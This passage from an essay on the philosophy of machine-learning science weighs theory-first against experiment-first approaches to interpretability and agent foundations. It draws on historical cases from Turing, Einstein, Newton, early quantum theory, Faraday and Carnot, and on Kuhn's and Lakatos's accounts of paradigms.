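They also say that learning mechanics mostly describes coarse statistics and isn't meant to explain everything. It might predict how fast a language model's error will fall without predicting that the model will plan rhymes. They compare it to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and expect the two fields to support each other. Theorists could give interpretability firmer foundations by identifying the variables that matter during training. Interpretability researchers could give theorists specific results to explain, such as why training on clock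 arithmetic produces waves.

The proposal by Simon and colleagues supports the concept-first view less than its title might suggest. They want theorists to embrace experiments, and they say the field should develop like a science, not like a branch of mathematics. Their evidence includes laws that researchers found by measuring networks, such as the regular decline in error as networks and datasets grow. They also admit that theory still plays little part in everyday training.

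*Singular learning theory*, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, tries to explain which solutions learning favours. In many models, including neural networks, different settings of the weights can produce exactly the same behaviour. The theory measures how complex a solution is by a number λ, which is smaller when more of the nearby settings work almost as well. With n examples and an average error L, Bayesian learning favours the solution with the lowest value of approximately

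nL + λ log n

Suppose a simple solution has L = 0.50 and λ = 2, and a more complex one has L = 0.49 and λ = 5. With 1,000 examples, the totals are about 514 and 525, which favors the simple solution. With 10,000 examples, they are about 5,018 and 4,946, which favors the complex one. The theory therefore predicts that learning can jump from one kind of solution to another as data accumulates.

The main objection is that this describes Bayesian learning, which takes into account every possible setting of the weights at once. Gradient descent starts from one setting and follows one path, and it may never get near the solution with the lowest total. Supporters cite a 2024 study in which Jesse Hoogland and colleagues estimated λ while a small language model trained in the ordinary way, and found that it changed in stages that matched changes in the model's behaviour. This suggests that λ is worth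 tracking, but the study doesn't derive those stages from the rule that gradient descent follows. We also can't tell from the value of λ which mechanism a network has learned.

### Frankle's defence of empiricism

Jonathan Frankle, a computer scientist best known for experiments on removing weights from networks, defends empiricism, the view that careful experiments on the networks people use count as science in their own right and that researchers can decide what to measure without waiting for a theory.

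In 2018 Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin trained image classifiers, deleted the smallest weights, reset the rest to their starting values, and trained again. Networks with less than a fifth of their weights often became as accurate as the full network. They learned less well when the remaining weights were given new random values instead. Frankle and Carbin proposed the *lottery ticket hypothesis*, that a large network contains small subnetworks which happen to start with values that suit training. The procedure failed on some larger networks until Frankle and others reset the weights to their values from early in training, rather than from the very start. The idea and its correction both came from experiments, and theorists later proved related results about random networks.

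An empiricist could fairly say that none of the theories above has yet produced as much that applies to large, practical networks as experiments have. The belief-state results are most exact on processes that researchers invented, the world-model theorem doesn't describe the agent's internal structure, and learning mechanics is still largely a research programme. But the lottery ticket experiments show only that the small subnetworks exist, not what they compute. The network that worked with three bits is a harder case for Frankle's side. Its belief states were spread across every layer, and the researchers found them because they had already calculated all 36. Somebody who examined the layers one at a time would have had little chance of finding them.

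## Historical analogies and what they can show

People have studied trained networks for only a few decades, so both camps also look for precedents in older sciences. A precedent can show that something is possible, such as reaching a deep concept without experiments, but it can't show how often an approach works or that it suits trained networks. To argue that it suits them, someone has to compare the older subject with trained networks and get the history right. Several of the historical accounts used in this debate need correcting.

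### Turing and the clerk

Altair models agent foundations on Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation. In *Agent foundations*, he says that Turing had considerable experience with computers, wanted to understand computation so that people could build better computers, and very probably didn't need experiments to understand it.

He is probably right about the experiments but not about the rest. In 1936 a "computer" was usually a person who did calculations for a living. A commenter recalls from Andrew Hodges's biography of Turing that Turing was working on a problem in pure mathematics. This was the *Entscheidungsproblem*, named in his paper's title. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann had asked for a mechanical procedure that decides whether any given statement of logic is valid. To prove that no such procedure exists, Turing first had to say what a mechanical procedure is.

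He worked this out by imagining a clerk with a pencil and squared paper. The clerk uses a limited set of symbols, sees only a few squares at a time, and has a limited number of states of mind. The clerk's next step depends only on his state of mind and the symbols he sees, so a table can list every case. For example, a table for adding 1 to a binary number needs two rules. Starting from the right-hand digit, the clerk changes a 1 to a 0 and moves left, or changes a 0 or a blank to a 1 and stops. This turns 1011 into 1100.

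Once he had this definition, Turing could prove things about every possible machine. A modern version of his argument starts from the assumption that some program H can always determine whether another program will eventually stop. Somebody could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of what H predicts. H is wrong about D either way, so H can't exist. No number of experiments on actual machines could have established this, and it is the kind of result Altair hopes to prove about agents.

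Turing also had a check that Altair doesn't have yet. Alonzo Church had answered Hilbert's question slightly earlier using a very different definition, and the two definitions turned out to cover exactly the same functions. When such different definitions agree, they have probably captured something real. Current definitions of agency disagree even about whether a chess program is an agent.

Altair accepts that thinkers need the right experience first. He doubts that Archimedes could have discovered the theory of computation but believes that people in Charles Babbage's time could have if they had needed to. That seems optimistic, because Turing depended on modern formal logic, which Gottlob Frege introduced in 1879, eight years after Babbage died.

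The precedent is much weaker for interpretability, which Altair leaves to experimenters anyway. Turing's theory describes what programs can and can't do in general, but it doesn't identify the algorithm a particular program uses. Green could master all of it and be hardly any closer to recognising the hash table in the computer's memory.

### Einstein and Mercury

Benson-Tilsen's example in *Koan: divining alien datastructures from RAM activations* was Mercury's orbit, which he thinks would have been a poor route to general relativity. The point of the orbit nearest the Sun slowly moves round. After astronomers had allowed for the pull of the other planets, about 43 seconds of arc per century remained unexplained, where a second is 1/3600 of a degree. According to general relativity, the extra movement in each orbit, in radians, is

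6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

For the Sun, GM/c² is 1.48 kilometres. Mercury's average distance a is 57.9 million kilometres, and its eccentricity e, a measure of how elongated the orbit is, equals 0.206. The result is 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit, or 43 arcseconds over the 415 orbits in a century.

No one would have found this formula from the number 43. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall pointed out that gravity would also produce 43 if it weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. Like Green's sorted list, this small change improves the prediction and leads away from the right idea. But observation also ruled it out, because the same exponent would turn the Moon's orbit by an extra 138 arcseconds per century, and Ernest Brown's 1903 work on the Moon's motion excluded an effect that large.

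Mercury did play a part in Einstein's work, however. The Einstein Papers Project's *The Einstein-Besso Manuscript* cites a letter of December 1907 in which Einstein already hoped to explain the anomaly with a new theory of gravity. In 1913 he and his friend Michele Besso calculated what an early version of the theory implied. Their result was 1,821 seconds, as Weinstein (2022) notes. This was a hundred times too big because they had used a wrong value for the mass of the Sun. With the right value, the theory gave 18 seconds, less than half of the anomaly.

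*Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (Janssen and Renn, 2021) describes how Einstein kept the theory anyway. When he replaced its equations in November 1915, he got 43 arcseconds per century. He then told Sommerfeld that the earlier failure was one of three reasons for giving up the old equations. Yet in 1952 he wrote to the physicist Max Born that the theory would be convincing even if nobody had known about Mercury's perihelion motion.

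Benson-Tilsen is right that Einstein did not derive general relativity from Mercury's orbit. He started from an old observation, that bodies of different weights fall equally fast, and from the thought that a falling person would not feel their own weight. But for eight years he also had a known value to match, the unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit, and his first theory failed to match it. Historians disagree about how he found the final equations. Einstein later gave most of the credit to mathematics, while Janssen and Renn have argued from his notes that he found them largely by repairing the earlier theory.

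The comparison fits passive recordings of a network fairly well, but it fits interventions less well because Einstein couldn't move Mercury closer to the Sun to see what would happen. A researcher who gets a puzzling result from a network can change the network and take many more measurements.

### A world without orbital mechanics

Eliezer Yudkowsky made a well-known case for the concept-first view in a fictional dialogue, written in 2018 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which worked on mathematical problems in AI alignment. The characters live in a world with aircraft and cannons but no calculus, where some people still think the Sun circles the Earth. Alfonso, a visitor, assumes that a pilot can reach the Moon by pointing a craft at it and correcting the course on the way. Beth, a mathematician, puts the chance of success at roughly zero. She is trying to work out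 how to fire an imaginary cannonball so that it circles an airless, perfectly round Earth forever. Alfonso keeps objecting that nobody will launch rockets from cannons.

*Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* makes the same comparison without the characters. Its point is that someone who can't solve the easy problem of the cannonball isn't ready for the hard problem of the Moon. A reader who knows some physics can see what Beth is missing. The cannonball stays up if its path curves downwards exactly as fast as the Earth's surface does, which happens at a speed of

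√(gR) = √(9.8 × 6,370,000) ≈ 7,900 metres per second

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and R is the Earth's radius.

The dialogue makes MIRI's view easier to understand but isn't evidence for it. Yudkowsky chose which concepts his characters would lack, and he gave Beth the problem that leads to them. Beth could have given Alfonso all the same answers if she had been working on the wrong simplification.

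Isaac Newton imagined a cannon on a mountaintop, but he also had a great deal of data. Johannes Kepler had found the laws of planetary motion in Tycho Brahe's measurements, and Galileo had studied falling bodies. Newton could also test his idea on the Moon, which is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as the Earth's surface is. If gravity weakens with the square of the distance, the Moon should accelerate towards the Earth at 9.8/60² ≈ 0.0027 metres per second squared. The size and period of its orbit give the same figure. Countless other laws of gravity are mathematically possible, and people needed observations to find out which one holds.

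The dialogue is more persuasive about projects in which people can't learn from repeated failure. Even with a complete theory of orbits, Soviet engineers missed the Moon by about 6,000 kilometres in January 1959, and they hit it in September only because they could try again. If people might not get a second attempt at building a very powerful AI system, they have a good reason to want a theory first, though not a reason to stop experimenting with less powerful systems in the meantime.

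### Twenty-five years of rough quantum theory

Vaintrob's main example in *We have in fact reverse engineered alien datastructures* is a theory of the atom that physicists used between 1900 and 1925, even though they thought it made no sense. They took ordinary orbits and added rules about which ones an electron could occupy. In Niels Bohr's 1913 model, a hydrogen atom at level n has an energy of −13.6/n² electronvolts. An electron that drops from level 3 to level 2 therefore gives off 3.40 − 1.51 = 1.89 electronvolts, the energy of the red line in hydrogen's spectrum.

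By Vaintrob's account, which he calls "somewhat cartoonish", Heisenberg and Sommerfeld turned a table of numbers from this theory into a matrix. Heisenberg then realised it could explain many separate results at once.

Historians give a different version. Arnold Sommerfeld taught Werner Heisenberg and extended Bohr's model, but Heisenberg did the decisive work with Hendrik Kramers. *On the verge of Umdeutung in Minnesota* traces Heisenberg's 1925 breakthrough to his paper with Kramers on dispersion, the way a material bends different colours of light by different amounts. Kramers's biographer calls that paper the "direct, immediate, and exclusive precursor" of the new theory, and another historian, more cautiously, calls it the immediate predecessor. Max Born then recognised Heisenberg's tables as matrices.

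Kramers and Heisenberg relied on Bohr's principle that quantum results must merge with classical ones for large orbits. In suitable units, an electron in orbit n circles with frequency 2/n³, while a jump from orbit n + 1 to orbit n gives off light with frequency 1/n² − 1/(n + 1)². For n = 100 these frequencies nearly match, at 2.00 and 1.97 millionths, but for n = 1 they are 2 and 0.75. Small orbits therefore had frequencies that nobody observed. Kramers replaced them with the frequencies of jumps, each of which belongs to a pair of levels.

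Heisenberg went further and replaced the electron's position with a table that has an entry for every pair of levels. He multiplied two such tables by the rule

(xy)ₙₖ = sum over m of xₙₘyₘₖ

The rule goes through an intermediate level m because the frequencies of successive jumps add up. A drop from level 3 to level 2 gives off 1.89 electronvolts and a drop from 2 to 1 gives off 10.20, which add up to the 12.09 given off by a drop straight from 3 to 1.

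This version supports Vaintrob's argument better than his own does, because it shows how the rough theory helped physicists identify which quantities to replace and what the replacements had to agree with. Erwin Schrödinger reached an equivalent theory in 1926 by starting from waves, which supports Vaintrob's claim that many approaches lead to the same result.

But Heisenberg also made a conceptual leap when he stopped describing orbits. The rough theory could also give correct results for the wrong reasons. In 1916 Sommerfeld found the correct formula for the fine splitting of hydrogen's lines, although his theory left out electron spin, which is part of the real explanation. The same approach failed on helium, which has only one more electron.

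Interpretability researchers have no established theory, like classical mechanics, that a new theory should agree with in large cases. Vaintrob nevertheless thinks their field is in some ways past the stage of the old quantum theory. He suggests that different approaches in physics converge because details often have little effect at larger scales. For example, the average of many rolls of a die follows a bell curve whether or not the die is loaded. If the details of networks also have little effect at larger scales, a rough starting point matters less, but he leaves that argument for later posts.

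### Whether physics is an unusually easy subject

Some readers of Vaintrob's post object that physics is easier than other sciences because physicists can collect almost unlimited data and check a theory quickly, so they can start with a poor guess and still reach the right answer. Vaintrob replies that researchers have even more data on networks and can check ideas even more easily, although what they want to understand is more complicated and less suited to elegant mathematics.

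His reply is convincing for predictions, which anyone can check by running the network again, but less so for explanations. For example, the Clock formula fit one network fairly well even though that network used the Pizza method. Physicists had similar trouble with Sommerfeld's formula, but experiments on other atoms showed them that something was wrong.

Another reader points out that physicists have only one universe to understand. Twenty-five years is a reasonable time to spend on laws that hold everywhere. But two small networks trained to do the same addition can use different methods, and companies release new language models every few months. Vaintrob's analogy therefore works best if networks have a lot in common. The studies of card shuffling suggest that they share general principles but differ in the details.

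The reply about parts, which is harder to answer, comes from a commenter who argues that physics has advanced because physicists can understand a large system by understanding its parts. The commenter quotes the mathematician Jules Hedges on subjects where this fails. In neuroscience, we understand single neurons well but not groups of them. In game theory, a player who wants the highest payoff is easy to predict, but a game between two such players can have several stable outcomes, and it is hard to predict which one they will reach.

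Physics wasn't always easy to divide into manageable parts either. Physicists could explain hydrogen with Bohr's model, but they couldn't build on that to explain helium, which has two electrons, until they had the new quantum theory in the late 1920s. So whether a subject divides into manageable parts depends partly on the concepts people use, which supports the concept-first view. Experiments can also reveal the divisions, as they did for the transformer that Shai and colleagues trained on five hidden processes, though nobody knows how much of a language model divides so neatly.

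### Faraday's needle

Michael Faraday's experiments on electricity and magnetism came decades before James Clerk Maxwell's equations, so they look like a clear case of observation first. Benson-Tilsen treats them as an exception because Faraday could handle the phenomenon directly. The history suggests that the phenomenon was not always easy to see, even with direct access.

In 1820 Hans Christian Ørsted found that an electric current deflects a compass needle. Several people then tried to produce a current with a magnet, expecting the current to be steady. In 1825 Jean-Daniel Colladon pushed a magnet into a coil of wire in Geneva. He had put his meter in another room so that the magnet wouldn't disturb it. By the time he walked over to look, the needle was back at zero, because a current flows only while the magnet is moving.

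In 1831, Faraday wound two coils on an iron ring and saw that the needle attached to one coil twitched only when he connected or disconnected the battery attached to the other. Like Colladon, he had hoped for a lasting effect. Colladon's expectation determined where he put the meter, so his mistake supports the milder version of the recognition claim. But an assistant watching the needle could have corrected the mistake without any new concept.

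Faraday developed a new concept, the line of force, largely through his experiments. Steinle, who described exploratory experiments like Dufay's, found the same style of work in Faraday's notebooks. Faraday knew little mathematics, and Maxwell turned the lines into equations in the 1850s and 1860s. Maxwell calculated from laboratory measurements of electricity that electromagnetic waves would travel at about 311,000 kilometres per second. This was close to the best measurement of the speed of light at the time, about 315,000, so he concluded that light was an electromagnetic wave.

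Faraday's experiments alone did not rule out alternatives to this concept. Wilhelm Weber explained the same effects with forces that act directly between distant charges, and many physicists preferred his theory until Heinrich Hertz produced electromagnetic waves in the 1880s. Faraday's case shows that experiments can lead to a new concept, but also that scientists can have good data and two incompatible accounts of it for half a century. Researchers who can steer a language model with a direction in its activations may be in a similar position.

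### What Carnot learned from steam engines

Both sides can cite the history of the steam engine. Thomas Newcomen built a working one in 1712, and engineers improved the design for more than a century before 1824, when Sadi Carnot published a theory of how much work an engine could get from heat. Carnot reached his main result by thinking about an ideal engine instead of testing real ones.

In modern terms, an engine that takes in heat at temperature T₁ and releases it at T₂, both measured from absolute zero, can turn at most 1 − T₂/T₁ of the heat into work. With steam at 150°C and a condenser at 40°C, the limit is 1 − 313/423, or 26%. For every 100 units of heat it takes in, an ideal engine does 26 units of work and releases the other 74 as heat. It can also run backwards, using 26 units of work to take 74 units of heat from the cold side and deliver 100 to the hot side.

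Suppose a better engine gets 30 units of work from 100 units of heat. It could drive the ideal engine backwards and have 4 units of work left over. The hot side would get back all the heat it had supplied, so the extra work would come entirely from cooling the cold side. A ship could then cross the ocean by chilling the water around it. Since this is impossible, no engine can be more efficient than the ideal one, whether it uses steam, air or anything else.

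Altair wants this kind of result from a theory of agency, one that doesn't depend on what the agent is made of. But Carnot chose his question because engines already existed and mattered, and he relied on other people's measurements of steam and gases. He also thought heat was a fluid that engines passed on without using any up. In the 1840s James Joule's experiments showed that work and heat can be converted into each other, and Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson then had to rebuild Carnot's argument on that basis.

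One concept that came out of the repair was entropy. In the ideal engine, the heat taken in divided by its temperature equals the heat released divided by its temperature, since 100/423 and 74/313 are both 0.236. Clausius named the quantity behind this equality in 1865. *Mech Interp Lacks Good Paradigms* used entropy as its example of a concept without which measurements make no sense. The example still works, but people developed the concept by studying machines they had built without understanding.

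Neural networks, like early steam engines, worked before anyone had a good theory of them. But Carnot's limit on efficiency applies to all heat engines, so it doesn't explain what is wrong with one that leaks. Finding out whether a particular chatbot is deceiving its users is more like diagnosing a leak.

### Forgotten failures

All these cases are famous because something in them worked. The critic who replied at length to *Agent foundations* argues that this makes armchair theory look much better than it is, because people remember that Einstein trusted his equations and forget the many elegant theories that failed. The critic adds that computation may have been unusually easy to formalise. Many other intuitive ideas have never had a neat mathematical definition, and agency could be one of them.

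Another reader responds by listing concepts that came from philosophical or mathematical thinking, including Galileo's idea of instantaneous velocity, Einstein's analysis of simultaneity, information theory, and Schrödinger's prediction that genes are an "aperiodic crystal". This reader agrees that failures are forgotten but says that most experiments also produce nothing useful. Rare successes can still justify an approach if they are valuable enough.

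To compare the records of theory and experiment, the two of them would need to know how many projects each approach attempted and how valuable the resulting concepts were. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 theoretical projects produced 5 important concepts and 10,000 experimental projects produced 100. A history of science would then contain twenty times as many successes from experiment, but experiment's success rate would be only twice as high (1% against 0.5%). If a concept from theory were four times as valuable as one from experiment, theory would have produced twice as much value per project. Nobody has counted the projects or agreed on how valuable the concepts were, so the exchange can't settle which approach has the better record.

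It is also hard to decide which successes belong on the list. Schrödinger used an estimate of gene size that other scientists had obtained by exposing fruit flies to radiation. The historian Alexandre Koyré thought Galileo had done few of the experiments he described, but in 1961 Thomas Settle repeated Galileo's experiment with a ball rolling down a slope and found it worked well. Stillman Drake later found records of measurements in Galileo's notes. If Galileo was doing such experiments while he developed his concepts of motion, those concepts can hardly count as products of thought alone.

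The critic has a better argument that doesn't depend on the historical record. Bad hypotheses tend to fail when tested, so experimenters find out when they are wrong. The critic says that theorists who can't think of a relevant experiment have no way to discover that their mathematics doesn't apply to anything. That is too strong, because a proof can fail, a definition can give absurd answers in familiar cases, and independent definitions can disagree. But these checks mostly show whether an idea is consistent and fits what people already believe about agents. They are much less likely to reveal that everyone's idea of an agent leaves out something important.

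The other reader's best point is that the problem should determine the approach. Turing's question was about every possible procedure, so experiments couldn't have answered it. Hydrogen's spectrum could have followed many formulas, and nobody could have found the right one without measuring the spectrum. Whether all sufficiently capable agents must have some property is more like Turing's question, and Richens and colleagues answered one such question with a theorem. Finding out what a particular network does with the word "rabbit" is more like finding hydrogen's formula, because it requires measurement.

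### Whether interpretability already has a paradigm

Applying Kuhn's account of how sciences develop to a new field is itself an analogy. He thought a young science has competing schools with no shared basis, until most researchers adopt one paradigm. They then do normal science, his term for solving puzzles within that paradigm. Results that don't fit, or *anomalies*, accumulate until there is a crisis, in which researchers question their basic assumptions. The crisis ends when they adopt a new paradigm.

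Williams and colleagues note that interpretability is commonly labeled "pre-paradigmatic", which would put it in the earliest stage. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (June 2025), interpretability researcher Lee Sharkey argues that the field inherited a paradigm from computational neuroscience and connectionism, an older tradition of explaining thought by networks of simple units. It took from them the ideas that networks represent things, that a representation can be spread over many neurons, and that several representations can overlap. Its methods also have precedents. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel looked for the images that made a cat's neurons fire most, and neuroscientists have switched off parts of brains by cooling them.

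Sharkey divides the field's history into waves, or small paradigms within the larger one. In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, researchers could make a contribution just by finding a neuron with an understandable role, because many people doubted that such neurons existed. Polysemantic neurons then caused a crisis. The second wave began in 2022 with the study of superposition. Researchers soon adopted sparse autoencoders, whose basic method neuroscientists had used since the 1990s. Sharkey thinks this wave is now in crisis too, because nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature, larger dictionaries split features up, and practical results are mixed.

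Sharkey tentatively suggests that a third wave could start from *parameter decomposition*, which divides a network's weights instead of its activations. For example, a network that computes 2x + 5y has weights (2, 5), which can be split in infinitely many ways, including (2, 0) + (0, 5) and (1, 1) + (1, 4). When y is 0, deleting (0, 5) doesn't change the output, but deleting (1, 1) or (1, 4) does unless x is also 0. The method looks for pieces that add up to the original weights and are as simple as possible, with as few as possible needed at a time. He expects it to solve several of the second wave's problems in theory, but says existing versions are not yet robust or scalable enough to prove this in practice.

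Adam Shai, who led the work on belief states, agrees in the comments that neuroscience has been an unpromising source of ideas. He thinks its concepts are the wrong ones, since researchers have for a few years had intelligent systems that are easy to experiment on and haven't got very far with them. He doubts that parameter decomposition is much of a departure, and rewrites Sharkey's description with "activation" in place of "parameter" to show why. He also asks what anyone should do differently if the field has a poor paradigm instead of none. Sharkey answers that he never called the method a new paradigm, and that whether the field has a poor paradigm or none may not matter much in practice.

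A commenter with a background in neuroscience questions whether the study of neural networks inherited its ideas from neuroscience. The commenter argues that many of the shared ideas date from a time when neuroscience, psychology and AI overlapped, and that scientists in nearly every field switch things off to see what happens. Another commenter complains that Sharkey's history leaves out most research on explaining AI systems, where people had already run into many of the same problems.

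Benson-Tilsen, who cares less about where the ideas came from, asks what to call a field that has no remotely satisfactory paradigm for the parts that matter, and suggests "pre-good-relevant-paradigm". Someone replies that one can just say the field lacks good paradigms. Benson-Tilsen wants a single term because he thinks such fields share features that should affect how people organise research in them.

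Sharkey and Benson-Tilsen can both be right, because a field can have shared methods and standards that don't lead to what its members most want to know. The shared standards may also be weaker than Sharkey suggests. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the field's scope and standards as still evolving and distinguishes six research orientations, each with its own goals and assumptions. In Kuhn's scheme, that could be a sign of either a field without a paradigm or one in crisis.

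Neither label supports putting theory first, either. One of Kuhn's examples of a field without a paradigm was the study of electricity in the early eighteenth century, when Dufay was sorting materials into two groups. The paradigm came from Benjamin Franklin and his successors, who were trying to explain experiments, especially those with the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Researchers can also sometimes make progress without agreeing on what exists. *Notes on Crowther and the "Interpretation" of Quantum Mechanics* (2025) points out that, on Kuhn's view, physicists can go on solving problems with quantum mechanics while they disagree about what the theory implies the world is made of.

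The same notes describe an alternative from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who judged a research programme by whether it leads to new predictions or survives mainly by patching. His test is easier to apply to interpretability than Kuhn's stages. When researchers found that sparse autoencoders underestimated the strength of features, they produced a series of corrected versions, which looks like patching. For parameter decomposition to do better, its supporters would have to use the pieces it finds to predict something not yet measured, such as which of a network's abilities will fail together if researchers delete one piece.
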